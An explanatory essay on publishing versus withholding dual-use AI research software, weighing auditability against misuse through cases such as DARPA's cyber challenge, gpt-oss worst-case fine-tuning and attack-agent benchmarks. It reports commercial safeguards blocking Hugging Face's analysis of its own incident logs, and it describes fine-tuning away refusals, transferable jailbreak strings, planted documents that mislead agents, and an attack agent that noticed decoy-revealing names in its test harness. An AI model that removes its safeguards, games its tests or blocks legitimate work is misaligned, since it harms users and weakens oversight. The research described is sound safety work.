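# Publishing AI research software for outside audit or restricting dual-use systems

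## What is released, what an audit is, and what dual use means

AI research software includes code, trained models, datasets, prompts for language models, and the tools used to test all of these. Much of it now consists of agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by running commands and reading the output. When a project ends, its team has to decide who else gets the software. Outsiders can check a result properly only if they can see the software that produced it, but some of that software would also help someone break into a computer or design a dangerous virus.

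Suppose a university team has built an agent that finds flaws in software. The agent reads a program's source code, guesses where a mistake might be, writes inputs until one makes the program crash, and then drafts a repair. Seven teams built systems of roughly this kind for the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. The rules required every finalist to publish its system as open source, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper. The imagined team is free to choose what to release, and the choice differs for each kind of file in its project.

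### The parts of a release

| Part | What it is | What an auditor can check | What a misuser can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that calls the model, runs tools and picks the next step | Whether the agent works as described | Point the agent at someone else's software |
| Weights | The numbers a model has learned in training | How the model behaves on any input | Run it unwatched and strip out its safeguards |
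| Training data | The examples the model learned from | Whether test answers leaked into training | Train another model with the same ability |
| Prompts | The team's written instructions to the model | Whether the instructions gave hints | Copy the method into another agent |
| Evaluation harness | The code that sets up tests, runs the agent and scores it | Whether the score measures what the team claims | Practise against it and tune an attacking agent |
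| Trace logs | The step-by-step record of each run | Whether the agent earned its score or cheated | Copy out any attack that worked |

Few projects have all six. A team that builds an agent on a language model rented from a company has no weights of its own to publish, so most of its contribution is in the code and prompts.

Publishing code also doesn't mean that anyone can run it. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the code of all seven competition finalists more than half a year after its publication and found the systems largely unusable outside the teams that wrote them. ATLANTIS, the winner, needed more than 20 machines and 42 tebibytes of storage in a cloud environment that had since shut down. Only four teams had added a version or a guide for running their system locally. Once Chin and colleagues had adapted ATLANTIS to run without the cloud, it found ten previously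 unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, across eight open-source projects. Such obstacles hinder auditors and attackers about equally, and the same engineering work removes them for both.

Trace logs are a harder case. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a security team ran an attacking agent called ARTEX against web applications that the team had surrounded with decoys. The team found in the logs that ARTEX carried a memory from one task to the next. In 22 of 176 runs, its tools returned notes from an earlier run on the same flaw. A table of scores would not have revealed this. The team is withholding the full transcripts and command logs because they contain working attacks, but it plans to publish the tasks, the scoring code, the harness and the result files for each run.

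Lee and Brumley (2026), by contrast, published all the code for *ExploitBench* and every transcript from the publicly available models. The study measured how far language models get in attacking V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Its bugs already had fixes, as did those in the Gingerbread study, so the different release decisions may reflect what the logs contained. The eight public models gained full control of the engine on only one of 41 bugs, whereas ARTEX broke into 15 of 20 undefended applications in one of the Gingerbread experiments.

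### Why weights differ from code and data

Training code computes a model's weights. It starts from arbitrary numbers, runs examples through the model, measures the error, shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Someone with both the code and the data can repeat the computation if they also have technical skill and enough computing power, according to Carter and Butchello (2026) in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The copy should perform about as well as the original, though its individual weights will usually differ because training involves chance.

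People with a model's code and data can recreate it only if they can afford the computing power to train it. Leading general-purpose models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so very few groups could rebuild one from its code and data, but many laboratories could afford to retrain a small protein model. Carter and Butchello therefore treat withholding only the weights as an effective restriction where training costs too much for most people to repeat.

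Someone who downloads the weights skips all of that. The expensive step is over, and what remains is to run the model on a suitable machine. The same person can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples, for instance until it stops refusing harmful requests. (Some people still can't: Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, point out that a licence to modify a model is worth little to anyone who lacks the computing power to do so.)

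Nobody can recall copies of code or weights once they are released. ARTEX's developer published it in July 2026 and withdrew it in October after people had abused it, but the Gingerbread team was still running its own copy in November.

### Open source and open weights

Software is open source if anyone may use, study, modify and share it. For an ordinary program, releasing the source code is enough, because people can rebuild the program from it. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, requires more for AI systems. Its Open Source AI Definition of October 2024 requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Volunteers who tested the definition found that the language models Pythia and OLMo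 met it and that Meta's Llama 2 and X's Grok did not, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. A model is open-weight if people can download its weights, even if its developer releases nothing else.

The definition requires information about all of the data but lets developers withhold some of the data itself, such as patient records. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier objected that this exemption makes no sense because a neural network's training data *is* its source code. The Open Source Initiative replies that without the exemption, open-source AI could hardly exist in medicine and would shrink to a tiny niche elsewhere. Schneier's objection is a strong one for auditors, who often can't tell from a description of a dataset whether it contained the test questions. It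 is less clear whether that should decide who gets to use the "open source" label.

An open-source licence also cannot forbid misuse, because it has to allow use for any purpose. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research collaboration, comes with weights, data and code, but its licence restricts some uses. The Open Source Initiative thinks it would probably qualify as open source with different terms. So the team with the flaw-finding agent has to choose between calling its agent open source and banning attacks in the licence. The ban might not achieve much anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

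### Three kinds of audit

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an audit as a formal review against standards, policies or procedures. In arguments about release, people in AI usually use the word more loosely to mean reproducing a result, looking for flaws in software, or assessing whether a system is dangerous, and each of these requires different files.

Reproducing a result means running the experiment again to see whether similar numbers come out. For the flaw-finding agent, this requires the code, the prompts, the harness and access to the same version of the language model. If the team makes a claim about how training produced the ability, auditors also need the training code and data because, as the Open Source Initiative points out, they cannot retrace how a model came about from its weights alone. A harness also depends on other people's software, which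 changes over time, so Lee and Brumley tied every component they could identify to a dated version. Even then, an honest result may differ on a second run because agents do not act the same way each time. The Gingerbread team analysed one run per task and says it did not measure this variation.

An audit for software flaws looks for mistakes in the code, such as a test environment that leaks information or a scoring rule that an agent can fool. The auditor needs the source code and the harness, preferably in working order, but usually not the weights or training data. The Gingerbread team found such a mistake in its own harness. It had run the applications in containers, which are sealed-off environments, and had given them names that distinguished the decoy copy from the real one. In seven runs, such a name appeared in ARTEX's commands or tool output. An outsider could find this flaw by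 reading the harness, but could hardly find it from the scores.

Assessing danger means finding out what a hostile person could do with the system. The assessors have to use it at length, preferably with its safeguards off, and they need a harness that distinguishes real successes from claimed ones. Source code and training data help less. The system doesn't have to be public. Lee and Brumley tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released publicly, under a collaboration agreement, and the model reached full control on 18 of the 41 bugs. If a developer plans to release weights, the assessors should have them beforehand so they can try the fine-tuning an attacker would try.

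A release can therefore be useful to one kind of auditor and of little use to another. *FORGE* (2026) studied how planted documents can mislead AI agents that do research on the web. It released mainly its evaluation code, summary results and a defence, and withheld the optimised documents and the scripts that build them. Other researchers can check the scoring and compare defences, but to reproduce the attack's success rate they would first have to rebuild much of the attack.

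### Dual use

Software is dual-use if it is useful for legitimate work and also for causing serious harm. The harm has to be serious because nearly any tool can do some. The legitimate and harmful uses of the flaw-finding agent share most of their steps. An attacker may take a published fix, work out which bug it repairs, reproduce the bug and build up to control of the program. Lee and Brumley observe that a security team goes through the same steps to decide which repairs are urgent. The two uses differ late in the process, when the attacker has to turn a demonstration into something that works reliably on strangers' machines and escapes detection. Carter and Butchello give the biological example of a tool that predicts how deadly a new virus is or how easily it spreads. Such a tool helps people who design vaccines and could also help someone design a worse virus.

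Whether to release a dual-use system depends largely on the marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If several comparable agents are already online, one more may add very little. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions can accumulate, so that the total risk keeps rising even though each release looks acceptable compared with the last one.

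### From full publication to no release

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide the decision into what a team releases, when, and to whom. The flaw-finding team could publish every part, under either an open-source licence or one that restricts use. It could also publish some parts and clean up or withhold others. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of how well language models break into systems, describes a plan to do this by sanitising attack outputs, execution traces and credentials before release. More restrictively, the flaw-finding team could give the agent only to applicants who meet stated conditions, perhaps with stricter conditions for the riskier parts (tiered access). It could keep the agent on its own servers and let people send it jobs through an API (an interface for other programs), so that the team can monitor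 use and cut it off. It could give auditors access and publish only their findings, or it could release nothing. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, thinks that in some cases even announcing a new capability could be dangerous.

A team can also choose when to release any of these. Partnership on AI's list includes waiting until a defence exists, until a date named in advance, or until some outside event, such as a rival group coming close to publishing the same thing. In a staged release, the team first puts out weaker versions or fewer parts and watches how people use them, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

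A team can always release more of a system later, but it can't reliably undo a release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the dividing line at downloadable weights. If the weights can't be downloaded, a developer can still update safety filters, revoke access or shut the system down.

### How computer security handles flaws

AI researchers borrowed much of their thinking about release from computer security. If someone who finds a flaw in a program publishes it at once, attackers may use it before a fix exists. Keeping quiet is no safer, because other people may find the same flaw and the vendor has little reason to hurry. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and the two normally go public together once it is ready. CyberScoop credits the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie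 Mellon University with pioneering this approach, and the center drew on 29 years of cases involving such flaws when it wrote *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* in 2017. A deadline keeps pressure on the vendor. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* explains that the center allows 45 days, which it already considers tough for a large organisation, and that a finder whose vendor never answers may publish when the time the finder first proposed runs out.

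This solves half of the flaw-finding team's problem. Each flaw the agent discovers usually has a maintainer who can repair it, so the team can report it and wait. But no maintainer can patch the agent itself to make it harmless. Partnership on AI raised the same difficulty about realistic fake video, where the weakness is in human eyesight and it is unclear whom a researcher should notify.

Even the half that works is under strain. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who coordinates flaw reports for large open-source projects, described processes "bursting at the seams" under the volume of new reports. Stanley was tempted to stop keeping flaws secret if they had been found with a language model, assuming others could find them just as easily. In the same mailing-list discussion, Coopersmith (2026) pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of internet name servers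 who seemed to agree. In September 2026, Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* included the account of a developer who knew only roughly what an unpublished flaw was about and found it with AI agents well before the public patch came out.

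## The case for publishing research software in full

Supporters of full publication argue that outsiders cannot check AI research without the software behind it, and that withholding the software does little to stop misuse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed much of the academic case with co-authors in 2023 and 2024. Security researchers had defended publishing attack tools long before, and open-source organisations such as the Linux Foundation add arguments from ordinary software.

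In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting downloadable models. By early August it had 235 signatories, including OpenAI but not Anthropic, as Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development*. Supporters of publication don't all want the same files published. The letter is about weights, while security researchers mostly publish code, so the case for publishing everything combines arguments different people made for publishing different parts.

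### Checking requires the software

Researchers at the security company Endgame, now part of Elastic, argue in *Why we release our security research* that people can too easily overtrain a model or show only its best results, and that releasing the code and model makes this harder to hide.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that much research on safety and on how models work internally requires the weights. Companies that keep models on their own servers also retire them regularly, after which nobody can repeat the experiments. For agents, the code around the model matters as much as the model, because it determines what the agent can see and do. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) therefore calls for that code to be open and auditable too.

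Publishing software doesn't make anyone check it, and Kapoor and colleagues concede the same about model weights. Published code may not even run, as with most of the systems from DARPA's competition, but Chin and colleagues could get ATLANTIS working again because they had its code.

### Auditors who need permission

Supporters of publication object to developers showing everything to a few chosen auditors and publishing nothing, because an auditor who depends on the developer's permission isn't independent. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that the leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited many of the tests that safety researchers run, such as trying to get round a model's safeguards. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest.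 Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures.

A suspension also affects researchers who keep their accounts. Some choose milder tests or share their findings only with close contacts. Many preferred to test Meta's Llama models because they could download them and had no account to lose. This description comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, and it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start testing.

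Longpre and colleagues want companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow agreed rules, and to let universities or non-profits decide who gets access. They don't conclude that companies should publish their models. OpenAI widened the legal protection it offers researchers after reading an early draft. The proposal is the main objection to the premise that independent audits require publication, because auditors can be independent without it if companies keep their promises.

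Supporters of full publication reply that protection from suspension still depends on the company's promise, and that the company can leave its sharpest critics off its list of partners. This protection also doesn't give researchers the weights or the training data. Even a download can come with conditions, so an auditor is independent of the developer only if the licence is also open. Llama 2's licence, for example, ended access for anyone who used the model's outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

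### The marginal-risk argument

The argument about misuse starts from a comparison. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, call marginal risk the critical question about open models. It can be written as a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm if the team releases the system − expected harm if it does not

Suppose 100 criminal groups want to use a new attack agent, and 90 of them can already get one that is about as good. Releasing the new agent then adds only the harm the other ten can do with it, plus any extra harm the 90 can do because it is slightly better than what they could already get.

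Kapoor and colleagues turned this comparison into a six-step procedure. An analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst next presents the evidence that the release would add risk, estimates how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

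In a 2024 article in *Science*, summarised in Princeton Engineering's *For AI, secrecy often doesn't improve security*, Kapoor, Narayanan and co-authors argued that writing the email is generally not what holds a phisher back. A phishing email, which tricks people into giving up passwords or money, still has to get past the protections in mail services, browsers and operating systems. An agent that breaks into computers by itself is different, because the scarce resource in intrusions is expert labour. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered flaws, according to the law and policy journal Just Security, and turning a flaw into a working attack used to take experts a lot of time.

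| Step | Phishing generator | Agent that automates intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A fraudster sends convincing emails to many people | A criminal group points the agent at strangers' networks |
| Existing risk | Fraudsters already write such emails, by hand or with chatbots | Skilled groups already break in, but each attack takes expert time |
| Existing defences | Mail filters, browser warnings, protections in the operating system | Software updates, monitoring, several layers of protection |
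| Added risk | More and better emails, which meet the same filters | Attacks by people who lacked the skill, and less time between a flaw's discovery and its use |
| Cost of defending | Fairly low, since a few mail and browser companies can protect most people | Higher, since every organisation has to install updates sooner |
| Main assumption | Filters don't depend on clumsy wording | Defenders use such agents at least as quickly as attackers |

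On this analysis, a team could publish the phishing generator with little worry, but publishing the intrusion agent would be more worrying unless comparable agents are already easy to get. Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk in one area of computer security, but they analysed tools that find flaws, and attackers had used such tools for years. They also warned against treating different cyber threats as one. Their result doesn't carry over to an agent that also exploits the flaws it finds.

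The choice of baseline can change the estimated risk of releasing a system. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares the risk when attackers make no significant use of AI with the risk when all of them use it fully. That comparison measures what AI as a whole adds to the risk from phishing or ransomware. A team deciding whether to release a system needs to know what that system adds to the AI tools attackers already have, which may be far less.

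Much of the case therefore depends on whether substitutes are available. The title of Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) sums up the view that restricting one powerful model, such as Anthropic's Mythos, achieves little once others catch up. Similarly, in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, attributes Mythos's success at finding flaws to the whole system around the model. It expects others to build comparable systems, perhaps with smaller models.

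The cost of hardware also limits misuse. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert guessed that a model like Mythos would need about 100 high-end processors, at roughly $10,000 a day, so a teenager who downloaded it could not simply run it. This weakens the fear of release, but it also weakens the argument from substitutes, because anyone who can't afford the hardware can't use the substitute either.

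Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the assumption that defenders will generally keep up. In biology, he worries that capable models might let people quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic viruses, while a defence would take years even in the best case. A small increase in the number of people who can do this would be a large marginal risk.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a comparison made on release day can't establish how much harm will follow, because others may later fine-tune the model. It also finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

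Kapoor and colleagues can accept most of this. They expect marginal risk to change as models and defences improve, and their procedure doesn't always favour release. When they applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk from open image generators and no easy defence. They also say the procedure isn't enough on its own to decide on a release, since it doesn't compare benefits with risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

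### Why security researchers publish attack tools

Security researchers developed their own reasons for publishing while working on ordinary software. The best-known example is Metasploit, a free toolkit that H.D. Moore founded and that includes working attack code. Greenemeier (2006), in *Q&A*, described it as a tool that both well-meaning and criminal hackers could use to test what a flaw allows.

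Part of the reason was that software companies often didn't believe the people who reported flaws. Some companies denied that a flaw existed, played it down or tried to silence the researcher through the courts, according to TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*. A working attack made a flaw hard to deny. Moore also ran a team that companies hired to break into their systems, and found attack code buggy and hard to maintain.

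Moore's other reason for publishing Metasploit was that secrecy favoured criminals, who were hoarding and trading attacks on unpublished flaws while disclosure rules kept the same flaws hidden from defenders. Ivanti quotes Moore as saying the toolkit was meant to "level the playing field against criminals". Moore accepted that some unskilled people would misuse the toolkit but considered this minor compared with the benefit.

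Publishers of such tools also say they mostly recreate what the best attackers can already do, so that defenders can prepare for it. Bejtlich sets out this argument in *Security community tools help intruders* before objecting to it. The Endgame researchers followed a more cautious version. They released a program that altered malware until it evaded a machine-learning detector, but they first considered whether attackers had easier methods, which was the case. They also published the best known defence alongside the program.

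In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, the security researcher Saxe extends the argument to AI. Saxe recalls that people had the same fears about Metasploit and fuzzing (feeding a program random inputs until it breaks), and thinks defenders gained more than attackers each time. To get the same benefit from AI, Saxe wants as many kinds of defenders as possible, including students and hobbyists, to have the strongest models.

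Safeguards on commercial AI models hindered Hugging Face's response when AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its staff wanted to use the models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

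Hiding source code also protects less than it used to, Hugging Face argues, because AI is getting better at working out what a program does from its compiled form. Attackers can then find flaws that only the vendor is able to fix. (Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, has nevertheless closed its source code.)

This last argument is weaker for attack tools than for the software they attack. If a company keeps a flaw in its product secret, someone else can still find it, whereas withholding an attack agent doesn't by itself leave any flaw unrepaired, and it means fewer people have the agent. Restricting access doesn't have to work perfectly to be useful. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, compares it to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table.

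Supporters of publication argue that restricting an agent also keeps it from defenders, while a determined attacker can steal it or build another. This is a good argument when many defenders need the tool and most attackers already have it. Even among security researchers, though, publishing is no longer automatic. Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's team for simulating attacks, expects that researchers will now pause by default to consider who will read their work.

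### Concentration of power

Narayanan and Kapoor write in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* that the biggest danger from AI may be the concentration of power in a few technology companies. If only the developer has a model, the developer alone decides how it may be used, who may study it and when to withdraw it. Kapoor and colleagues add that many products built on the same model may all fail in the same way.

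Governments can use the same point of control. In June 2026 the White House restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic found the rule too complicated to follow and withdrew both models from everyone, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, which is a benefit or a danger depending on the model.

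The main objection is that a free licence doesn't distribute much power by itself. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes in a foreword to Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues' *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) that an open system can remain inaccessible to most people because the data, computers and expertise are elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues agree that open models are unlikely to loosen the hold of the few companies that supply the hardware. Artzi, whose academic research depends on open models, notes that Nvidia stands to gain if many organisations train models and none grows large enough to design its own chips.

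People who download a model avoid the cost of training it, which Kapoor and colleagues put at about $6 million for the Llama 2 models at early 2024 prices. A university that could never afford this can adapt the model and decide for itself what the model should refuse. The benefit is much smaller for an agent built on a rented model, because the company that owns the model can still cut off everyone's access.

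### Flaws that nobody can patch

Users install fixes for ordinary bugs because those bugs threaten them. But if the flaw is that an AI model will help with an attack, attackers would have to install the fix, and they prefer the old version, which they already have.

Supporters of openness concede that developers cannot control model weights after releasing them. The signatories of the July 2026 letter admit this. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Microsoft quickly fixed its closed image generator after people used it to make nude images of Taylor Swift, and say that such a fix is impossible for an open model.

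The best answer that supporters of publishing have to misuse is to strengthen defences outside the published software. Bommasani and colleagues think some measures work better downstream, at choke points such as the websites that distribute harmful images. Mail services can improve their filters against machine-written phishing, and maintainers can fix the bugs that a flaw-finding agent would exploit. But this works only if there is something to fix and enough time to fix it. The Endgame researchers saw that there will always be "unpatched" people, new to the internet, whom fake text, images and voices can fool. They favoured publishing, but thought that a dangerous model should go to reviewers first and that not every amateur attacker should have the full GPT-2.

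### What would refute the case

Most of these premises are empirical. If auditors who saw only a system's outputs found as many errors as auditors with the code, data and logs, checking would not require publication. If auditors invited by companies reported serious faults as readily as outsiders, and kept their access afterwards, the argument from independence would be much weaker.

The argument from substitutes would fail if people who had no comparable tool began attacking successfully after a release. Saxe would expect observed breaches to surge if a shortage of new flaws had been holding attackers back, and promises to support restrictions if the evidence ever favours them. The claim that secrecy protects little would be wrong if restricted systems rarely leaked and rivals took years to match them. Researchers could also measure whether releases bring in new competitors, an effect that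 Kapoor and colleagues say is still largely undocumented.

Evidence can't settle how much power a company should have, or who has to prove their case while the evidence is incomplete. Zuzanna Warso argues in Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023) that code is a form of expression, so a government that restricts it needs concrete evidence of harm and must keep its response proportionate. Amodei doesn't want a ban on open weights but wants developers to test any sufficiently capable model before release, which puts the initial burden of proof on developers.

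Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps needed to show an added risk from open models. Warso would take this as a reason not to restrict the models, while someone who shares Amodei's view would take it as a reason to do the missing tests first.

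## The case for withholding dual-use systems

The case for withholding applies only to some systems. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) first made this case in full in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accept that open source has so far done more good than harm in most software and AI. But they expect some future general-purpose models to be exceptions because they could help people cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They think developers should withhold such models at first but might publish them later, once society can cope better with the danger.

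Seger and colleagues call a model open source if anyone can download its weights and architecture (the code that specifies its structure), so their argument is mainly about open weights, though much of it also applies to a published agent. The argument has five premises, and the first doesn't support much on its own.

### A release is permanent

Seger and colleagues write that a published model has no "undo" function. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, if a developer discovers that a released model is unacceptably dangerous, the only remaining measures are outside the model.

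A team has a reason to wait, since it can still publish next year. Waiting is useful if the team expects to learn more about the danger in the meantime, but harmful if defenders need the agent now.

Publishing a system is permanent, even if the system is harmless. This is a reason to examine the system more closely before releasing it, and whether to release it depends on what the team finds.

Withholding isn't fully reversible either. British government guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, warns that private code drifts away from the public version, so publishing it again safely takes more and more work. Restrictions can also fail. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to selected researchers, and someone leaked them a week later.

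### People can remove the safeguards

Some safeguards are separate programs that check what a model produces. Seger and colleagues report that anyone running the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting one line of code. Fine-tuning can remove trained behaviors, such as refusing dangerous requests. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can at least inspect the examples customers use.

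Published weights can also weaken the safeguards on other models. Researchers used the open models Vicuna and Llama 2 to compute strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were not public.

Later work supports this premise. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. It concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards on any model, so developers can only hope to make this harder. That could still be worth doing if it stops people with little money or skill.

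Safeguards are often even easier to remove from an agent. If a rule in its code or prompts stops the flaw-finding team's agent from scanning strangers' networks, anyone with a text editor can delete that rule. If the agent runs on a rented model, though, the safeguards of the company providing the model remain.

### One misuse can outweigh many benefits

Most people who download a model will do something useful or harmless with it. The argument for withholding is that a single catastrophe could cost more than all of this is worth. On average, publishing does more harm than good if

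added probability of the catastrophe × its cost > benefit of publishing rather than withholding

Suppose that publishing a model brings $100 million more in benefits than keeping it on the developer's servers, and that a catastrophe would cost $200 billion. Publishing is then the worse choice if it raises the chance of that catastrophe by more than 1 in 2,000.

Seger and colleagues add that a single misuse may be cheap. They estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but only 0.2 to 6 cents to run on a 750-word prompt. An attacker who needs just one critical flaw in a power grid's software may not need many prompts. (Larger models cost much more to run, as Lambert pointed out about Mythos.)

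Nobody can measure a probability of 1 in 2,000 for something that has never happened. Someone who thinks the probability is 1 in 500 will withhold the model, while someone who thinks it is 1 in 50,000 will publish it, and there may be no data to settle the disagreement. The same arithmetic can also count against withholding, because if defenders could have used the model to prevent a catastrophe, keeping it from them carries a small chance of an enormous loss.

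### Fixes are slow and don't reach every copy

Publishing flaws in ordinary software usually helps defenders because patches are fairly easy to write, normally remove the flaw completely, and reach users through automatic updates. Seger and colleagues doubt that this carries over to AI. Developers often can't tell which part of a model causes a bad behaviour, and if the model learned it from the training data, they may only be able to make it rarer. Seger and colleagues add that some misuse can only be reduced by changing institutions rather than the model.

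A fix also has to reach people who use copies of the model or have built products on them. Attackers won't install it, and many honest users won't either. Many developers already neglect updates to ordinary open-source components, and a safety update to a model may remove something users like. For example, someone who makes nude art with an image generator has good reason to keep the version that allows it.

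Seger and colleagues conclude that publishing AI tends to favour attackers, but they call this tentative because the balance between attack and defence varies with the model, the use and the parts released. The conclusion only partly holds for the flaw-finding agent, because maintainers can repair the flaws the agent finds.

### The benefits of openness without publication

Withholding is much easier to defend if outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over AI are possible without publication. Seger and colleagues propose substitutes for each. For scrutiny, developers could give private access to auditors chosen by someone else, invite outsiders to attack the model before release, or pay people who report safety problems. Seger and colleagues also suggest democratic oversight of developers' decisions as a way to spread control.

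They concede that these substitutes have shortcomings. The proposals for scrutiny look more promising than the proposal for control, because the company would still hold the model after a public vote on its policy.

More recent versions of the argument allow more systems to be released. Özcan and colleagues want developers to set concrete, testable safety criteria for each release and to publish nothing that fails them. This requires a test that can detect danger before anyone outside the developer has the system.

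### OpenAI attacks its own model

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Before the release, its researchers tested the worst case by training the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and computer security (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, which is of little use for judging a copy whose refusals someone has removed.

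The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. The model kept its general abilities, which supports the premise about safeguards. They then trained it further in each field and compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

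| | Biology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Biology questions and web searching | 264 practice hacking puzzles, with a command line and web access |
| Effect | Large gains on several tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gains, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | Worse on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, about equal on an outside group's | No better on any test |
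| Compared with other open-weight models | Usually the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Compared with people | Above experts on some written questions, below them at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No human baseline; the team expected a professional to solve most puzzles |

In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the trained model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training. OpenAI released the models and said the study contributed to that decision.

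The comparison with rival models is probably the most reliable part. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same dangerous training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. If a rival still matched gpt-oss in the comparison, it really was about as capable.

The test is weaker evidence about what people might do with the model later. OpenAI's researchers spent a limited time searching for dangerous abilities, with fairly small training sets and simple tools. People who have the weights can keep searching for years with better tools. In the security tests, the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, and better software around the model might reduce such failures. Most of the test questions were also harmless substitutes for steps in an attack, and nobody measured how much further a novice would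 get with the model's help. Such a test can give a strong reason not to release a model, but a reassuring result covers only the methods the testers tried.

Outsiders could only partly check the study. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and its model card lists recommendations it did not adopt. OpenAI also withheld the dangerous version's weights and described its training only in outline, so nobody else can repeat the experiment exactly.

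Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against relying only on comparisons with rivals. They want developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases.

The study gave OpenAI a reasonable basis for releasing gpt-oss, but it provides little evidence about stronger models. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues judged leading models to be well below the level of expert attackers. Mythos Preview's results in Lee and Brumley's test show how much models had improved by 2026.

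### Cal.com closes its code

Cal.com closed its source code in April 2026 after five years as an open-source project. Its appointment-booking software is not dual-use in any serious sense, but the decision raises the related question of whether AI has made ordinary source code too useful to attackers. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, chief executive Pumfleet (2026) explained that breaking into an application used to take a skilled person a lot of time, whereas an AI model can now search public code systematically. Pumfleet compared keeping code open to handing attackers "the blueprints to the vault".

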